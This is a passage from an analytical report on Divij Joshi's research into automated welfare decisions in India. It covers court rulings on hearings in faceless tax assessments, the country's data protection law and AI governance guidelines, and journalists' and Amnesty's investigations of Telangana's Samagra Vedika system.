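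The right to a fair hearing is easier to apply. It generally includes notice, access to the evidence and a chance to answer it, and in some cases the official must also give reasons. Joshi argues that automated systems often fail on these points because nobody can explain the output and the software can't consider new evidence. Although the software can't do this, an agency can have an official hear the person and correct the result, so a court can require a hearing without banning the system.

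This has happened in tax. When Joshi wrote, taxpayers were already complaining to several high courts that they had received no personal hearing. Taxheal's *Assessment Order Quashed* reports that the law now requires the tax department to hold a video hearing if it proposes to change a taxpayer's assessment and the taxpayer asks for a hearing. In the case it describes, officials scheduled the hearing for 25 March 2025 but issued the final order on 17 March. The court held that this breached natural justice.

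Other courts have ruled the same way. In January 2026 the Bombay High Court said that an assessment without an effective personal hearing is liable to be quashed (Dutta, 2026, *Bombay HC Quashes IT Assessment for Breach of Natural Justice*). In another Bombay case that month, officials had not told a trading company the basis for the notice against it, which concerned a gap between purchase values and import invoices (Singh, 2026, *Section 144B*). The Delhi High Court (2026) rejected the department's argument that considering written submissions was enough in a faceless appeal. The judges accepted that the official could stay hidden, even "behind curtain", as long as the taxpayer got an oral hearing.

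In one case, officials said they couldn't hold a video hearing because the system lacked the function. The High Court still found the order invalid, according to TaxTMI's *Court Invalidates Tax Assessment for Denying Hearing, Citing Breach of Natural Justice*. That ruling may matter most for other agencies, since it means an agency can't deny someone a hearing because of its own software's limits.

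These decisions support Joshi on procedure, but they don't test his arguments about vague powers or irrelevant facts, because the courts could rule without examining the algorithms. It also isn't clear that automation is to blame for the missing hearings. Nathani (2026), in *Assessment Without Personal Hearing Invalid*, points out that officials do much of the assessment work in the last months before a legal deadline, which is a good reason to expect shortcuts with or without software. The problem has continued despite the rulings. Taxheal's *Assessment Set Aside as Failure to Provide Mandatory Faceless Personal Hearing* (2026) describes another such case in August 2026.

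Welfare claimants are in a weaker position than these taxpayers. A company with a large tax bill has a statutory right to a hearing and can pay a lawyer to go to the High Court, but a family that loses subsidised grain may have neither that right nor the money for a lawyer.

### Indian law in 2025 and 2026

Sharma points out in his article that India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives people no right to refuse an automated decision or to have one explained. Section 7(b) also lets the state process personal data without consent to provide subsidies, benefits, licences and other services. Sharma argues that the Act's transparency requirements therefore don't reach the welfare systems most likely to exclude people, and he makes a similar criticism of the 2025 draft rules. Even people who can have inaccurate data corrected may not know which item led to a refusal.

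A 2025 bill in the state of Karnataka went further for gig workers, requiring platform companies to disclose the main parameters their systems use to allocate work and set earnings. Sharma asks why a delivery driver should be able to learn how an algorithm sets their pay when a pensioner can't learn how one stopped their pension. The question is fair, and the bill suggests that lawmakers don't consider such disclosure impractical.

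The national government has chosen a voluntary approach. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) set out seven principles, including accountability and "Understandable by Design", but also "Innovation over Restraint". The ministry wants a flexible framework that it can adapt as the technology changes, in discussion with experts, industry and civil society. Madhyamam's *Proposed AI framework may entrench bias against minorities, groups caution* reports that the guidelines reject "compliance-heavy regulation" and call a separate AI law unnecessary for now.

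The government's case has some merit, but it is a much better argument against technical rules than against the duties Joshi wants. A statute that lists particular techniques could soon be out of date, and the 2021 study found that unclear definitions had left agencies unsure which systems a policy covered. But the duties to give notice, reasons and a hearing would mean the same thing for a rule-based program from the 1980s as for the newest model.

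The government also argues that existing law can deal with the harms. The examples in Madhyamam's report are the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, whereas Joshi relies on constitutional limits that courts must enforce against the state. Critics in that report reply that marginalised people often lack the money and support to challenge an opaque system in court. One of these critics is the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, whose *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) is openly hostile to the ruling party and calls the spread of AI systems in India "unregulated".

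The critics' point about access to courts is a problem for Joshi too. He concludes in the chapter that a response will probably have to come from the higher courts, because so little of Indian administrative law is in statute. Courts can only act on the cases that reach them, and Kodali's petition shows what can happen when a case arrives without the agency's records. The transparency duty Joshi proposed in 2020 would therefore make his 2022 argument much easier to use.

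Some lawyers now want a right to a human decision. *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance* (Chaudhary, 2026) begins with Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in the state of Jharkhand who died in 2017 after her family lost its ration card because it wasn't linked to Aadhaar. Chaudhary attributes her death to starvation and says that no official had considered her case. A human decision might have helped her family. But officials in Telangana already have the final say on ration cards, and because they must justify overriding the software, it is easiest to agree with it. A right to a human decision would do more if officials also had to give reasons for a refusal.

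## Who has used the work, and what came of it?

The clearest use of the AI Observatory is in The Reporters' Collective's 2024 investigation of welfare algorithms in Telangana and Haryana. The Collective, a donor-funded Indian newsroom, credits Joshi as a writer on both stories, alongside Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav Shrivastava. The investigation is good evidence that journalists found the database useful, but Joshi's involvement makes it weak evidence that the database reached people who didn't already know him.

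### Where the 2024 investigation came from

In *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, Shrivastava (2024) writes that the team based its hypothesis on Joshi's earlier research into automated welfare decisions and on Shrivastava's own story about Samagra Vedika as a tool of mass surveillance. He doesn't specify which research by Joshi he means. The team knew that states were profiling welfare claimants without publishing any evidence that the systems were accurate, and local newspapers were reporting complaints of arbitrary exclusion.

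In *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)*, Tapasya (2024) describes collecting examples from media reports and government documents into a database to decide which schemes to investigate. The Observatory was "very helpful during this exercise". The team chose its cases from the resulting list, which had three national schemes and more than six run by four state governments.

### More than 50 requests

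The team wanted to find out how the systems worked, how many people they had harmed and how officials used them. Its most ambitious goal was to get the source code. The RTI Act lets people inspect government files as well as ask for copies, and the reporters hoped to find the code among the files on each system's deployment. If that failed, they planned to ask for the datasets and the logic behind the decisions. They also wanted procurement documents and the minutes of meetings between officials and companies.

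They filed more than 50 RTI requests. Tapasya asked two national and six state departments to open their files, and also sent requests to 16 district and 16 sub-district offices to improve the chances of getting information. Almost all the national and state departments avoided the questions or gave incomplete answers, and many passed the requests to other departments.

In the eastern state of Odisha, officials using an IBM data management tool had denied food assistance to more than 5 million people in 2015. The food department refused Tapasya's request, saying it had not "specified" the information. Tapasya appealed, travelled to Odisha for the hearing and won. Officials then let Tapasya inspect more than half a dozen files, with someone watching to prevent photographs, and promised copies of the relevant parts. The department never provided the copies, even after the appeal authority told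 it to.

Requests from the excluded people themselves worked better. Tapasya persuaded some of them to ask how the government had used their data to classify them as ineligible, and the replies stated clearly that the exclusions came from algorithmic decisions. These replies connected particular refusals to the software, which is otherwise hard to do because typing errors and officials' own choices can also lead to refusals. To show that the software was wrong, the reporters still had to compare its output with the family's actual circumstances.

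Some local offices also released lists of excluded people, but these had thousands of names and didn't indicate which of them were eligible. In Odisha, Tapasya took the lists door to door. In Telangana, the non-profit ASEEM introduced the team to families who had lost their cards. Many of the cases therefore came from activists and court petitions, which are more likely to involve people with strong complaints. The cases show that serious errors happened, but not how common the errors were.

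The overall numbers were the hardest thing to get. According to Shrivastava, the team worked them out from "jumbled data sets" that governments had presented in courts and the state assembly. The Telangana totals came from papers in the Supreme Court case brought by ASEEM's SQ Masood, who shared them with the reporters. Without his lawsuit, no court would have ordered a recheck of cancelled cards, and the team could have said little about scale.

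The interviews with officials are more relevant to Joshi's legal argument. Officials told Tapasya that they accepted the decision on their screens and investigated a case only if someone filed a grievance. This supports Joshi's claim that an official may sign a decision without exercising judgment. But some of the officials spoke off the record, and a court would need evidence it could test.

The reporters had hoped to publish three parts but published two, on Telangana and Haryana, so the Odisha fieldwork did not get its own story.

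### The refusal to release the code

Telangana's IT department refused to release Samagra Vedika's source code or the formats of the data it used. It said the company, Posidex, had "rights over" them, according to the Pulitzer Center investigation. Posidex declined an interview.

The RTI Act's exemption for commercial confidence applies only if disclosure would harm a company's competitive position. Even then, the authority must release the information if it is satisfied that a larger public interest warrants disclosure. Amnesty International points out in its explainer on Samagra Vedika that the department merely asserted the company's rights and did not consider the public interest.

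The department had a reasonable case for protecting the code, since Posidex sells similar systems to other states. Its case for withholding the data formats was much weaker, because they describe how the government organises its own records. A competitor would learn little from a list of the fields in a vehicle register.

This problem extends beyond Telangana. Amnesty International says outside audits of government algorithms have almost always depended on the agency having built or legally owned the software. When a private company owns it, officials usually reject requests for the code. A government could avoid this by requiring access for auditors in the contract, which would be easier than arguing about the company's rights after the system is in use.

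To calculate how often Samagra Vedika was wrong, the reporters would have needed the threshold the state had set for a match and a sample of real records to check by hand, as well as the code.

### What the team says it achieved

In May 2024, four months after the stories came out, Shrivastava said they had started a significant debate about government algorithms, in which technology policy experts called for the source code to be public. He said representatives of the excluded families were planning to use the stories in court as evidence of harm. He also said that NITI Aayog, the national government's policy think tank, had noted the stories internally as a warning about the risks of "digital public infrastructure", meaning shared government systems such as Aadhaar.

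All of this is the team's own account. The NITI Aayog claim is the most interesting, because it suggests people advising the national government took the findings seriously, but it is the hardest for an outsider to check. Officials can discuss a story internally without changing anything, and Shrivastava does not mention any change to the systems.

The investigation has had a clearer effect on other people who study these systems. *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India*, a short Reuters Institute guide based on Rebelo's fellowship paper, uses the Telangana and Haryana cases as examples. It advises reporters to start with the people affected, request contracts and evaluation reports, and work with lawyers and civil society groups, much as the team did. The guide does not name Joshi or the Observatory, so it is at most an indirect result of his work.

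### Amnesty International's explainer

Amnesty International ends its April 2024 explainer by thanking "Divij Joshi and other independent researchers" for "foundational work" that made the explainer possible. Amnesty describes them as people who had worked to report on the effects of Samagra Vedika, so it was probably crediting the journalism at least as much as the 2020 database.

For the explainer, Amnesty took its working hypothesis from testimony the journalists had collected in their investigation. The hypothesis was that the matching software was excluding eligible families in the search for fraud. Amnesty also used RTI replies to journalists and other researchers to learn how the state's data was structured, so that it could design realistic test records. The state had refused to release the data formats, so these details presumably came from other replies, some of which named the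 databases the system used.

Amnesty planned to submit several versions of the made-up records to the commercial software behind Samagra Vedika, varying features such as the number of true matches. It wanted to know how accurately the software found real duplicates, whether it excluded eligible people, and whether it did so more often for some groups. The audit ended because of the price of access, and researchers who buy such software may also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Amnesty argues that governments should require companies to give auditors a free version with accessible code.

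Amnesty's explainer shouldn't count as separate confirmation that families were wrongly excluded, because its evidence for this comes from the Al Jazeera journalists. The two projects also overlapped, since Amnesty was working on its audit throughout 2023 and one of its researchers, David Nolan, commented in the Telangana story. Amnesty International's (2024) press release says the explainer "independently builds on" the Al Jazeera investigation, which is fair for the technical part, where Amnesty did its own analysis of entity resolution.

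The 2024 survey of algorithm registers for the Global Partnership on AI also names the Observatory, but only as a register to compare with others.

### The Centre for Internet and Society

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) has been a collaborator from the beginning. Its email announcing the launch, *Invitation*, names Joshi and CIS as the organisers. In its call for contributions to what became "Reclaiming AI Futures", CIS said the publication would add to Joshi's work on the Observatory.

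The relationship continued after the fellowship. *AI for Healthcare* (Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues, 2024), a CIS study of how Indian hospitals and technology companies build and check medical AI, lists Joshi as one of three reviewers. Through surveys and interviews, the researchers found heavy reliance on outside vendors and on datasets from richer countries, and little agreement on what an audit should involve. Many organisations concentrated on data privacy and security. The researchers recommend some form of internal or external audit, partly because most healthcare institutions buy their systems from others.

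This last point is close to Joshi's own concerns, but he was a reviewer rather than an author, and his contribution isn't described in the credits. The study is also mainly about medical tools, such as software that helps to read scans, rather than how the state decides who gets a benefit. Joshi's role as a reviewer shows that CIS valued his judgment, but not that the Observatory influenced the findings.

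Two of the study's researchers later worked on a project closer to the Observatory. Their report, *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (Nayyar and Sengupta, 2026), accompanies a repository on AI in the public sector. A UNESCO network of civil society and academic organisations developed it from September 2025 to April 2026. Joshi reviewed the researchers' earlier study, which is a professional connection but isn't evidence that they drew on his database.

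### Similar projects

Several other projects try to make government algorithms in India easier to examine or challenge. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, tracks facial recognition through Project Panoptic, which Global Voices calls the most comprehensive public database on the technology's use in India. Amnesty International followed its explainer with the *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, a general guide for investigators. India's IT ministry selected CivicDataLab to develop *ParakhAI*, a plan for auditing high-risk systems with the public's help.

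| Project | What it records | How current it is | Link to Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Panoptic | Government contracts for facial recognition, more than 120 by 2024 | Running since 2020; Global Voices still gave the 2024 count in 2026 | Global Voices mentions none |
| Amnesty's explainer | How Samagra Vedika probably works, and the failed audit | A single report from April 2024 | Thanks him by name |
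| Amnesty's toolkit | Methods for investigating systems, with no register of them | December 2025 | Does not name him |
| ParakhAI | A procedure for audits, with no results so far | CivicDataLab gives no date | CivicDataLab mentions none |

Project Panoptic is the most similar project to the Observatory, but it probably didn't grow out of Joshi's work, because it began in 2020 and he didn't launch his database until that December. Their totals aren't comparable, because Panoptic counts contracts and a police force can sign several for one system. A contract is strong evidence that an agency bought the technology, but gives little indication of how the agency later used it, as the Delhi police showed by using theirs at protests.

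Amnesty's toolkit is more useful for the next stage, when an investigator knows a system exists and needs to show what it does. It describes what to do with different levels of access. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the code and the data behind a welfare algorithm and could test it directly. In France, they had the code and used public data to simulate the results. In Sweden, they had neither, but got data on the outcomes of the social insurance agency's system and found that it disproportionately flagged women, people on low incomes and people with foreign backgrounds. The Swedish data protection authority then investigated, and the system was shut down.

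The Swedish approach may be the most promising for Telangana because it doesn't depend on the vendor's code. Researchers would need to know whom Samagra Vedika flagged, whether each flag was correct, and how the results compared with those for a random sample of claimants. The court-ordered recheck provided only part of this because it had no random sample.

The toolkit also warns that community-led registers are "challenging to build and maintain". Joshi's fellowship funded him for ten months, long enough to build a catalogue but not to keep one current for years.

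ParakhAI would involve the public much earlier than any of these investigations could. CivicDataLab proposes consulting the public before a system is developed and continuing to assess the system once it is in use, with ways for citizens to report discrimination or exclusion. This could catch problems like wrongly matched cars before thousands of families lose their grain. CivicDataLab says its framework "will enforce" these steps, but an open-source framework cannot force a state government to follow it. Joshi wanted transparency and accountability written into law for this reason. Without a legal duty, an agency that refuses to explain its software to a journalist can also refuse an audit.
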